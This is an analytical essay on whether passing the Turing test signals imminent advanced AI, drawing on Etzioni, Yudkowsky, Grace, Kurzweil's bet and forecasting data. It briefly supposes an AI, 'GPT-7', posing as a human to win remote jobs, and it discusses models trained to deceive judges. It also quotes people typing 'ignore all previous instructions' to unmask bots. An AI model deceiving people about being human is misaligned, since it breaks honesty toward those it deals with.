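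The most important criticism here is that passing teaches us nothing about AI. Gonçalves answers by citing two discoveries. Machine-learning systems improve markedly once their data and computing power exceed certain thresholds, as Turing had conjectured, and machines can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. He asks who would have said beforehand that learning and using language requires no intelligence. That is a fair question for people who, as soon as a machine acquires a skill, decide that the skill never required intelligence.

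Still, researchers made both discoveries by building language models, and both would be true even if nobody had ever given one a Turing test. Gonçalves shows that machines with fluent language are an important achievement, but not that a pass adds much to what we would otherwise know about them.

### Humanlikeness and membership

Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist at UC San Diego who worked with Jones on the experiments that GPT-4.5 passed, thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than raw intelligence. He told the university in 2026 that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people can, so brainpower is no longer the real issue.

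The best evidence for his reading is that GPT-4.5's win rate fell to 36% without the persona prompt. The researchers had changed only the model's instructions about whom to play. If the test mainly measured intellectual ability, those instructions shouldn't have made the difference between failing and passing. Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes like a human would, and that they may be better at appearing human than at figuring out what appearing human requires.

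That second weakness may not last. For a test in Finland, Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own persona prompt, and it passed using that prompt. Playing a character well is a skill, even with a script, but a much narrower one than Kurzweil and Kapor were betting on.

Segersven and Henttonen think a machine passes the Turing test by displaying credible membership in a particular social world, which gives humanlikeness a more precise meaning. They compare the test to imitation games that sociologists have run for two decades, without machines, to find out whether outsiders can pass as members of a group. Judges in these games catch the outsider when their ability to tell members from non-members exceeds the outsider's fluency, and Segersven and Henttonen think the Turing test works the same way. In one earlier study, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up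 in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns, a difficulty nobody would treat as a measure of their intelligence.

On this account, the result depends on the model, the prompt, how many recognisable signs of membership the real members share, and how much the judges know about what AI can do. Judges' knowledge can change quickly. If they believe that machines can't write slang, they will take slang as a sign of a human. Once they learn otherwise, the same model may start to fail, even though it is no less capable than before.

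Segersven and Henttonen argue that credible membership isn't trivial, and that people who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry, as Searle and Block are often read as doing, underestimate how much competence fluent interaction takes. People usually acquire that competence by spending a long time in a community. This seems right, and it's a good reason not to treat a pass as worthless. A machine that can pass as a Finn has learned a great deal about Finns. It might also be able to organise a conference or prove a theorem, but testing it on those tasks directly is the quickest way to find out.

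### Three separate disputes

Arguments about language models and the Turing test often make no progress because people are answering different questions: whether models have passed, whether passing implies intelligence, and whether the models are intelligent. Rapaport opens his January 2026 essay by laying out the positions. Some people believe that models have passed and infer that they think. Others agree that models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, as Searle's argument implies. Still others deny that models have passed.

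Whether a model passed, whether passing shows intelligence, and whether the model is intelligent are separate questions. French believed that passing implied intelligence and expected no ordinary machine to pass. Someone else might think the test proves nothing and still call the models intelligent because they do mathematics well. And a critic who says that a model isn't really intelligent hasn't given a reason to doubt that it passed.

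Rapaport thinks there are only various tests that resemble Turing's, so it is a mistake to ask whether models have passed "the" Turing test. He would rather ask whether a model has consistently passed many of these tests, with many judges. He thinks models have passed with the credulous public but not with "incredulous" judges, who know what to look for.

He compares a verdict in the three-party test to the result of a televised cooking competition. The winner isn't necessarily the best chef, because the result depends on the judges' tastes and the competing dishes. A Turing test verdict likewise depends on the judge's taste and on who the other witness was. Rapaport also asks whether the models passed in the "right" way, for example by using processes like human cognition. He considers this irrelevant to the verdict, since the judge sees only the output. Block would agree about the verdict,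 but he would say that whether it shows intelligence depends on the machine's inner workings.

Rapaport says that the models don't yet have human intelligence. He lists 18 requirements for it, among them remembering past conversations, caring about truth, and making plans and carrying them out. Parts of the list quickly became outdated. He wrote that language models only react, but they now work as agents that plan and complete long software tasks. It's harder to say whether they care about truth.

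People who want to know how near advanced AI is don't need to resolve much of this debate. If the test measures humanlikeness, a pass is still a sign that advanced AI is near if humanlike conversation and general ability tend to arrive at about the same time. Analyzing the word "intelligence" can't show whether they do.

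## The view that a pass is a poor warning of advanced AI

Some writers doubt that the Turing test is useful as an early sign of advanced AI, even if passing it is a real achievement, because humanlike conversation and general ability might arrive years apart, in either order. If conversation comes last, a pass will confirm that advanced AI exists, but too late to serve as a warning. If a machine passes long before general ability arrives, people may notice that little else has changed and stop paying attention.

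### Etzioni's canaries

*How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, a February 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, argues that a pass would come too late to serve as a warning. Its author, Oren Etzioni, then ran the Allen Institute for AI. He wanted a sign that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was close, just as coal miners once used canaries to warn them of bad air. He wrote that a pass is "the sign that human-level AI has already arrived." He added that many computer scientists expect superintelligence to follow quickly, which would leave little time to prepare.

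Etzioni and Kurzweil agree that a pass would show that AI had reached human level, and Etzioni objects that it would therefore come too late to be a useful warning. Passing a harder test is better evidence of human-level AI but gives less advance notice. The objection fails if a machine can pass while lacking much of what people can do, because a pass might then come early enough to be useful.

Etzioni proposed four canaries instead. The first was AI that decides for itself what it needs to learn, as a teenager who wants independence decides to practise parallel parking. The second was cars that drive as well as people do, and the third was AI doctors that can interview patients and deal with complications, not just read scans. The fourth was a limited Turing test. Etzioni told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked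 what he should do, but Alexa couldn't answer. He thought a substantive conversation with Alexa on a rich topic would be a real warning.

The five-minute games that GPT-4.5 won in 2025 are closer to this limited test than to the full one. Etzioni could therefore accept that result as an early warning and still say a full pass would come too late.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence...”*, accepts that several of these canaries would be good signs but asks why anyone should wait for them. A machine that could do a doctor's whole job would need so many abilities that human-level AI would probably be close behind. Yet Etzioni promised that after a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The reply compares this to withholding money for pandemic preparation until an epidemic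 has started. The criticism is fair because a sign that comes shortly before the event is useful only to people who can prepare quickly.

One commenter also noticed that AI was already making progress on the fourth canary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had raised the best score for language models on puzzles like the one about the trophy from 63% to 71%, while people scored about 92%. *Artificial Canaries* later proposed a more systematic method for choosing such signs and described the method as a prototype.

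### The smoke-filled room

Etzioni assumed that people would recognise the warning signs of advanced AI when they saw them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, had already argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that they would not.

Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups of three never reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. In other versions, 75% of students responded when alone, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

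Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so people stay calm while checking how the others react, and they see only other calm people. A fire alarm solves this problem, although it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. An alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too (this is called common knowledge), so people can leave without embarrassment.

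Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would create common knowledge that AGI was near. There might be plenty of signs, but people would always be able to argue about them.

Yudkowsky's case is partly historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that if the people doing the work can be so wrong, outsiders have little chance of recognising the signs. He chose these examples to fit his case, and he admits that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. But he argues that a breakthrough can feel equally distant whether it is two years away or fifty to someone who doesn't yet know how to achieve it.

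He also doubted that confident forecasts about AI had much basis. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. In a survey he cites, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Other researchers in the same survey, asked about every "task" instead, said 44 years.

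Yudkowsky's point about which achievements come first is the part of his argument that applies best to the Turing test. Suppose experts think ten feats are equally hard for a machine, but have misjudged each one by a different amount. The first feat a machine manages will probably be one whose difficulty they overestimated. We then learn something about progress in AI, but also that the feat was easier than we thought. Yudkowsky thinks this happened with chess. Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov mainly showed that a computer could play superb chess using methods that were little use for anything else. He was more impressed by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat human champions at Go, because its methods looked more general.

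By this standard, the 2025 pass resembles AlphaGo more than Deep Blue, because OpenAI built GPT-4.5 as a general language model rather than to play the imitation game. But judges had only five minutes, and convincing someone in that time may be easier than people had assumed.

Yudkowsky seems to have expected AI to become good at conversation late in its development. He treated an AI that seemed smart in conversation as more or less an AGI already. He also imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold "a truly sensible conversation with a human." He invented the scene as an illustration, so it would be unfair to judge it as a forecast, but he and Etzioni clearly expected a similar order of events.

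### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thought he was wrong about fire alarms. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rings, and the people sitting with actors stay where they are. She thinks alarms mostly help by alerting people who haven't noticed the fire, such as those who are asleep. In schools and dormitories, people also leave because someone in authority will be angry if they don't.

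Grace doubts that people usually need an alarm to respond to danger. When there may be a fire, one person asks whether anyone can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. Concern about the ozone layer grew in roughly this way. Small groups of scientists investigated, a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported them, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible.

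Evidence can therefore help without convincing everybody. Grace says it is easier to ask "have you seen GPT-3 though?" than to announce that AI seems scary, because the listener can't dismiss GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, as the speaker being nervous. A Turing test pass could help in the same way, by giving people who are already uneasy something to point at.

Yudkowsky could accept most of this. If natural alarms are rare for every kind of danger, people may well respond to many dangers too late. He and Grace disagree more about what happens before AGI arrives. Yudkowsky expected the situation to stay about as unclear until very near the end, while Grace expected evidence and concern to build up, so that people could choose when to act.

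Grace also points out that fire alarms exist because somebody built them. A government could build one for AI by deciding now what it will do if a machine passes a particular test. The Long Bet already has fixed rules, but only a wager depends on the result.

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has now managed all of them, but, as Yudkowsky predicted, none has persuaded most people that AGI is imminent.

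Opinion has still shifted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (June 2026) follows a panel that includes experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. That looks like the gradual process Grace described. But the median expert still did not expect AI to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation until 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047. A machine had passed a three-party test a year earlier, but these forecasts do not suggest that the panel took the pass as a warning that advanced AI was near.

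### A pass that reassures people

A pass could even make people less worried. In 2021 a blogger listing ways that AI researchers might become alarmed included a scenario in which the alarm can be silenced for a while. In it, a future model, "GPT-7", passes a serious Turing test, with judges chosen for their skill and paid well for correct answers. But the model isn't capable of anything dangerous, so people conclude that AI is safe.

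In another version, GPT-7 poses as a human and applies for remote jobs at leading technology companies. It gets hired about as often as people do, but rarely keeps a job for more than a few weeks. Policymakers who have heard the hype about the model take this as proof that humans have abilities software can't match. The blogger gave the whole scenario a 5% chance, but didn't claim a good basis for the number. About three years later, a commenter thought the scenario pretty much described the situation with GPT-4.

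The people in this story are right that GPT-7 is harmless, but they are wrong to feel reassured about its successors. An early warning is only useful if it comes from a machine that isn't yet dangerous, so people will always be able to cite that machine's harmlessness as a reason not to worry. GPT-7's sacking shows that getting through an interview and doing the job are separate abilities, but not whether the second is one year behind the first or thirty.

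### What forecasters expected

Forecasters have disagreed widely about when a machine would pass a hard test, and about how much time would be left afterwards.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated long-term risks over four months. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" by 2060 and the median expert by 2046. The AI specialists among the experts also gave 2046, though only nine of them answered.

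These dates are not forecasts for the Turing test alone. To count as advanced AI in the tournament, a single system had to do four things:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test reliably;
- answer questions very well across many fields;
- do well on interview-level programming problems;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

A system can't meet all four conditions without passing the Turing test, so anyone who forecast 2060 for all four should have forecast 2060 or earlier for the Turing test. The forecasts also closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

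A survey after the tournament bears more directly on Etzioni's argument. It covered AGI, defined as AI cheap and capable enough to fully replace human labour or to change the world about as much. The median superforecaster gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and the median expert 25%. The typical participant thus expected a machine to pass a two-hour Turing test long before AI could replace human workers, so a pass would be an early sign. However, participants were not rewarded for accuracy, and Hadshar points out that their answers were inconsistent. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072, but only about 26% had given it at least an even chance by 2070.

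The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so the tournament's track record doesn't settle whose dates to prefer.

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has given much earlier dates. In February 2025, shortly before researchers announced that GPT-4.5 had passed a five-minute test, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 7 February 2029. By October 2025, it had moved three months later, to 10 May 2029, with the middle half of the probability running from November 2026 to October 2033. Forecasters didn't bring the date forward after the announcement, perhaps because they had expected the result or because they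 thought a five-minute game revealed little about a much longer one.

In October 2025, the 525 forecasters who had answered Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) put the chance of a pass at 85%. A month later, the chance was lower, at 52% and 55%, on two play-money markets listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?* Some of the doubt has little to do with AI's ability. A commenter on another play-money market, *AGI When?*, thought nobody would ever train an AI to lie as well as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose "by the letter."

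Metaculus also asked how long AGI would take to arrive after an AI passed a weaker "silver" Turing test. The median answer from 41 forecasters was about 16 months. If the 2025 result had counted as a silver pass, that forecast would have put AGI in the summer of 2026.

In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety defined AGI as a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who could consult experts, and gave it a 31% chance of arriving by 2030. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* found this definition odd, arguing that people might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy. The commenter added that another AI might pass but have no economic effect because it was too expensive to run or because regulators restricted it.

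People disagree about whether a pass comes decades before AGI, 16 months before it, or at the same time, so it is hard to plan around a pass as a warning.

### If the 2025 result counts

By the time GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, AI had long since beaten the best humans at chess and Go, and Etzioni had credited it with superhuman accuracy at analysing medical images back in 2020. The pass therefore came well after AI had mastered several narrow skills. The abilities that matter more for advanced AI mostly came later:

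| Ability | Earlier level | Later level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| The 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics | at most 4 resolved in any year | 32 resolved in six months (to early December 2026) |
| Speed-up in coding, according to Anthropic's staff | 1.25 times (about September 2025) | 4 times (April 2026) |
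| OpenAI research tasks that take a person two to four hours | 23% completed by agents (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |

The FrontierMath scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The count of open problems comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis by djbinder (December 2026). The coding figures are staff estimates collected in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which settles on a roughly twofold speed-up after weighing lower estimates. AI has improved even at forecasting. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026, AI was approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd, though it remained far behind professional forecasters.

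*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives the best indication of how far this has gone. It estimates that agents finished such tasks unaided 46% of the time, though the rate varied a lot with the work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. It is debatable whether this counts as AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, but it is much closer than anything available in early 2025.

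If the 2025 result counts as a pass, it came roughly a year to a year and a half before these advances. GPT-4.5 could do very little of what the table describes, which contradicts the idea that a pass must mean human-level AI has already arrived. The result fits Etzioni's fourth canary much better.

The evidence on Etzioni's other canaries is mixed. According to Waymo's own analysis, its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026). But California barred them from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure, the sort of unusual situation that worried Etzioni. OpenAI's figures are weak evidence on whether AI can decide for itself what to learn, because they cover tasks that people gave the agents.

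A pass can come first and still be a poor warning. There is only one history to judge from, and the same improvements in general-purpose models probably lie behind both the conversation and the mathematics. An observer might have learned nothing from the pass that the models' other abilities didn't already show. But those other abilities could mislead too. In July 2025, AI could solve about one in twenty of the hardest FrontierMath problems. Someone who looked at that result and ignored the Turing test might reasonably have become less concerned, yet AI was solving nearly all of those problems fourteen months later.

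### If only a Long Bet pass counts

The Long Bet, which requires hours of hostile interviews, is still open. By that standard, a pass comes after everything in the table. Anyone waiting for Kurzweil to win before taking advanced AI seriously would still have no warning, even though AI has already resolved famous problems that defeated mathematicians for decades.

A pass could come long after advanced AI. The median Metaculus forecast for a machine passing a long, adversarial Turing test is May 2029, almost three years after the wave of mathematical results began. In the September 2026 report *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds on schedule, AI will be doing AI research more than a year before the forecast pass.

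Etzioni's conclusion holds up well here, but he gave only part of the reason. He thought a pass would come late because the full test requires human-level ability. A Long Bet pass may also come late because developers have little reason to train a machine to lie for hours.

The date of a pass also depends on when somebody holds the test. According to a commenter on *AGI When?*, the bet's organisers seem committed to running one in 2029 at the latest. If they wait until then, a machine that could have passed in 2027 will be recorded as passing in 2029.

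## Why false claims of passing were expected before a real one

Other people will have announced a pass before anyone runs the Long Bet's test, as Kurzweil expected. He wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005, p. 295), in a passage he quoted again in 2014, that machines able to pass the Turing test "will not arrive on a single day" because people define the test differently. For a while, people would announce passes and knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself," would debunk them. By the time people broadly agreed that a machine had passed, machines would have been able to pass for a long time.

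Kurzweil was therefore predicting two kinds of mistake. Early on, people would announce passes that hadn't really happened. Later, because agreement would come so long after the first real pass, there would have to be a period when machines could pass but many informed people still denied it.

When the University of Reading announced the Eugene Goostman result in June 2014, people around the world wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning his bet with Kapor. He told them it was too early, and that an "era of premature announcements" had begun. His refusal carries some weight because he stood to win the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) records that when the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, asked whether the chatbot had settled it, Kapor replied "Not at all."

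### Easy tests come first

A premature claim can appear without anyone lying. Suppose machines improve steadily and people use twenty versions of the test, from a five-minute chat with volunteers to hours of hostile interviews. A machine will pass the easiest version first, perhaps decades before the hardest. The person who ran the easy version may report the result accurately, and will naturally call it a Turing test. Readers may then wrongly assume that the machine could have passed the hard version too.

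The rules of Kurzweil's own bet almost guarantee that false claims of passing will come before a real one. *The Singularity Is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, describes those rules as much more difficult than other interpretations of the test, so people are likely to claim that a machine has passed when it has only met an easier standard.

Turing left organisers free to make the test easy. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* criticises him for not specifying how many judges a machine must convince or how qualified they should be. An organiser who wants a pass can therefore choose untrained judges and short games. But an organiser with no stake in the result may well choose the same, because volunteers are easier to find than experts and five-minute games are easier to run than two-hour ones.

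The character a machine plays can also make the test easier. Kurzweil objected that presenting Goostman as a child writing in his second language effectively restricted a conversation that was supposed to be "unrestricted". Judges could ask anything, but they could attribute bad answers to the character's age or limited English.

Two reports that a machine passed the Turing test may describe very different tests. Mike Hall (2026), in *Richard Dawkins and AI*, makes this point about headlines from 2023 and 2024 announcing that ChatGPT had passed. The headlines described different experiments under different conditions, and he compares them to news that somebody won a race, with no mention of the distance or the other runners.

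### Enough contests will produce a lucky pass

Even with the rules fixed, a weak machine can pass by luck. Suppose a machine has a 20% chance of fooling each judge, and the organisers count it as a pass if the machine fools at least 9 of 30 judges, which is the popular 30% mark. On average it will fool six, but the number varies from contest to contest, and its binomial probability of fooling nine or more is about 13%.

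One contest will therefore probably give the right answer, but ten contests will probably include at least one false pass. The machine has an 87% chance of falling short in any one contest, so its chance of falling short in all ten is 0.87<sup>10</sup>, or about 25%. That leaves a 75% chance that it passes at least once without having improved. Entering several machines in one contest has a similar effect. If five equally weak programs each face 30 judges, the chance that at least one of them passes is about 50%.

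This assumes that the judges decide independently and that only luck varies. In practice the rules vary too. If shorter games raised the machine's chance of fooling each judge from 20% to 30%, its chance of passing a single contest would rise from 13% to about 57%.

There have been many contests. Kevin Warwick, the Reading professor who announced the Goostman result, acknowledged that people had already applied the words "Turing test" to "similar competitions around the world." He was contrasting them with his own, larger event, and having more judges does make a pass by luck less likely. With 300 judges and the same 30% mark, the machine in the example would have to fool 90 of them, and its chance of doing so is less than 1 in 30,000. Raising the mark also reduces the chance, to about 1 in 4,300 if the machine had to fool 15 of 30 judges.

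Somebody who saw the results of all ten small contests would not be misled either. They would count roughly 60 fooled judges out of 300 and correctly conclude that the machine was well below the pass mark. But the public hears about the contest the machine passed, because a university has no reason to put out a press release saying that a chatbot lost, and few editors would print it.

Passes were still making headlines in 2026, when *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported in The Week that two language models had convinced people they were human. But the amount of attention a claim gets is a poor guide to the quality of the test. The Goostman claim brought Kurzweil messages from around the world. The far better supported GPT-4.5 result came when a machine that could chat was hardly a novelty, and it "barely made the news," according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets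 Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

### How much one report is worth

Someone who reads that a machine has passed needs to know how often such reports appear when no machine can pass.

Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any news, that some machine can really pass. If one can, there is a 90% chance that a report of a pass appears. If none can, the chance is still 50%, because the tests are loose and there are many of them. In 1,000 such situations, a machine can pass in 100, which produces 90 true reports, and no machine can pass in the other 900, which produces 450 false ones. Only 90 of the 540 reports are true, so a report raises the probability that a machine can pass from 10% to about 17%.

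If careful testing cuts the chance of a false report to 5%, the 900 situations produce only 45 false reports. Then 90 of the 135 reports are true, so the same headline raises the probability to about 67%.

| Chance of a report if no machine can pass | Probability of a real pass after a report | Probability of a real pass after no report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 12% | 4% |
| 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 5% | 67% | 1% |

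The first row uses the 75% from the ten small contests. Weak reports like those are nearly worthless as evidence, and in the first two rows the absence of a report would be stronger evidence than a report. If people announce passes on weak evidence and nobody is announcing one, machines are probably still bad at the test.

The 10% starting figure is invented, like the others, and it suits 2014 better than 2026. A reader who starts at 50% reaches 64% after a report with a 50% false-report rate, and 95% after one with a 5% rate. The quality of the test still matters a lot, but a reader who already thinks a pass is likely can reasonably believe a report of one on weaker evidence.

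People can also easily count the same evidence twice. Twenty newspaper stories about one contest count as one report. Ten contests that all use five-minute games and untrained judges are not ten independent confirmations either, because they may all share the weakness that lets a bad machine pass.

### Alarms that come too early

False claims can also affect how people treat later, better ones. In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares describe how this might happen with warnings about AI. The most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early. Other people correctly dismiss it because the technology isn't yet advanced enough to justify it. When the technology improves, it is hard for anyone to raise the alarm again, because society has learned not to take it seriously.

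Yudkowsky and Soares named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule in 2022 for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. They think he was probably wrong, but they point out that in science fiction, a machine's claim to have feelings is a bright red line that decent people take seriously. In real life, they write, a "dull reddish-brown line" comes first, and companies and governments get used to ignoring it as it slowly turns redder.

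The Turing test has led to a series of doubtful contests rather than the single dramatic pass that people imagined for decades.

A possible example of the effect comes from April 2026, when the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote in *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry* that, after long conversations with Anthropic's Claude, he had concluded it seemed to be conscious. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, wrote a dismissive reply. He reused a passage he had written about LaMDA four years earlier and told readers to "replace LaMDA with Claude," as the mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*.

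That could be habit or consistency. Marcus argued that these systems only match patterns in human language. If that was a good reason to deny that LaMDA was conscious, Claude talking better doesn't make it a bad one, though it also means that no improvement in conversation could change his mind. Habit is easier to spot when the original objection depended on facts that may have changed. Kurzweil rejected Goostman partly because it lost track of the conversation and repeated itself word for word. Anyone who rejects a later machine on those grounds has to check whether that machine has the same faults.

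Yudkowsky and Soares say that *all* alarms about AI follow this pattern, which seems too strong, at least for the Turing test. After half a century of weak claims, many people readily accepted the recent ones. Gonçalves wrote in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) that machines which appear human-like to ordinary people in conversation can pass. In *AI and the False Consciousness Trap* (2026), the economist Yanis Varoufakis thinks Dawkins went too far about consciousness, but mentions that the latest bots pass "with flying colours." Marcus worries about the opposite mistake. He told Communications of the ACM, in *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, that society is placing "truly massive bets" on AGI being close, in large part because language models arguably pass.

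Distrust of new claims can be reasonable. If nine reports from short contests with untrained judges were all wrong, it is sensible to doubt a tenth from the same kind of contest. But the tenth deserves less doubt if it comes from a much better experiment.

### Who moved the goalposts?

People who accept that a machine has passed often accuse the doubters of changing the rules. Dawkins complains of "a hasty scramble to move the goalposts." He thinks people accepted Turing's test while a pass was only hypothetical, and stopped accepting it once language models could pass.

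The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability that once seemed uniquely human, we start to regard that ability as mechanical, which lets us keep seeing humanity as special. Chess is the standard example. A friend of a Scientific American writer suggested imagining how today's AI would look to people in 1995, and thought most of them would call its intelligence humanlike or even superhuman.

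But the charge only fits people who changed their minds, and many critics didn't. Block published his objection in 1981, French in 1990, and Hayes and Ford in 1995, all when no machine was close to passing. In 2014, Marcus proposed a replacement test in which a program would watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it. After the GPT-4.5 result, he conceded in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that AI had passed, but added that it hardly mattered, a view he had held for at least a decade. Hall similarly replies to Dawkins that the test's flaws were obvious long before language models existed.

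Häggström instead criticizes researchers who avoid admitting a pass by bringing in "more rigorous and demanding rules." He thinks that if Turing could see Dawkins's conversations with Claude, he would say they clearly pass the spirit of the test. Turing might, but Dawkins knew all along that he was talking to a machine and had no hidden human to compare it with, so we can't tell from the conversations whether he could have told the difference. Kapor and Kurzweil had also agreed on hours of questioning in 2002, so demanding it now is not a recent evasion.

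Someone who sees a machine pass a test without having general intelligence may reasonably conclude that the test was easier than it looked, as many people did about chess after Deep Blue. But it is suspicious when someone accepts a test in advance, watches a machine pass it under the agreed rules, and only then says the rules were too easy.

The test can also get harder while the rules stay the same, because judges learn. In a 2026 response to Dawkins, Hagen Blix observes that millions of people now have to guess every day whether a person or a machine wrote what they are reading. They have learned to notice the machines' favourite words, flattering tone and needless summaries, and some test suspected bots by typing "ignore all previous instructions." Blix calls this making the machines "unpass" the test. This is a problem for Kurzweil's forecast, which mentions an "actual threshold" that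 machines cross once.

### Testing the forecast

Kurzweil was right that dubious claims would come, but this was easy to predict. Weizenbaum had called ELIZA a form of Turing's test long before 2005, and chatbot contests were already an annual event. With loose rules and many attempts, someone was going to announce a pass whether or not machines were getting close to a real one.

For the same reason, a false claim is weak evidence of when a real pass will come. Suppose the chance of at least one false claim in a given decade is 90% if a real pass is near and 80% if it is far away. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a real pass was near should raise that to about 11% after a false claim. A press item from June 2014, *Google futurist Ray Kurzweil and other experts say chatbot didn’t pass Turing*, carried the opposite argument, that having a test worth arguing about implies that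 AI is getting near the point where it might pass. This argument is weak because people also argue about machines that aren't close to passing, as they did about Goostman in 2014.

A change in the critics' objections is more informative. In 2014 Marcus objected that Goostman could only bluff its way through a short conversation about television. In 2025 he accepted a pass of sorts but argued that passing was unimportant. When well-informed critics shift from disputing the pass to disputing its importance, the machines have probably improved, even if the critics are right both times.

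Kurzweil also wrote that knowledgeable observers would "invariably" debunk the early claims. They did in 2014, but by 2024 they had begun to disagree with one another. At the SXSW festival that March, Kurzweil noted that some people believed GPT-4 already passed. He kept to his own date of 2029, while observing that most people now expected an earlier one. He also kept to 2029 in an interview with Science Friday that year. In September, Gonçalves published his view that machines could pass. Kurzweil's forecast implies this mixture of acceptance and denial once machines really can pass, but we would also see it if they were still falling short and some experts had been too generous.

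Kurzweil's timetable has been less accurate. At SXSW, according to Coconote's *Insights from Ray Kurzweil on AI Future*, a machine-made transcript, he expected "maybe two or three years" of people claiming a pass before everybody accepted it. By his own account, the premature announcements had started in 2014, so the period had already lasted ten years by then. There was still no agreement in January 2026, when Rapaport described the opposing camps.

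The broad consensus Kurzweil predicted might never form, because people may lose interest in whether a machine has passed the test before they agree on an answer. The University of Cambridge's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), which introduces an article in Science on better ways to evaluate AI, says that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

The forecast is also dangerous if people use it to dismiss every new claim as one of the premature announcements that Kurzweil warned about. It is only a reason to start with a low estimate, and doesn't show whether a particular experiment was sound. In the example above, a reader who assumes that every report comes from a loose contest will stay at 17% after a result that should have raised their estimate to 67%.

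Rules fixed in advance, like those of the Long Bet, protect against this too. Kapor and Kurzweil took months to agree on them, and even had to consider whether a judge could have nonbiological thinking processes in their brain and whether a machine could have biological parts. Because the rules bind them both, Kurzweil could not win the bet with Goostman, and Kapor can't ask for a harder test if a machine passes this one.

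Those rules could also be used to test Kurzweil's prediction of a delay. Suppose a machine passes the Long Bet's test in 2029 and nearly everyone accepts the result within a few months. Researchers could then give the same test to models from 2027 and 2028, using equally skilled judges so that improvements in judging don't skew the comparison. Anyone can keep a copy of a model whose developer has published its parameters, but companies would have to preserve the others. If the older models also pass, machines crossed the threshold well before people agreed that they had, as he predicted. If the older models clearly fail, agreement came almost as soon as a machine could pass, and he was wrong. He would also be wrong if people broadly agreed that a machine had passed, but a stricter test later showed that judges could still tell it from a human.

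## Weak and disputed reports of passing, 1966 to 2026

### ELIZA

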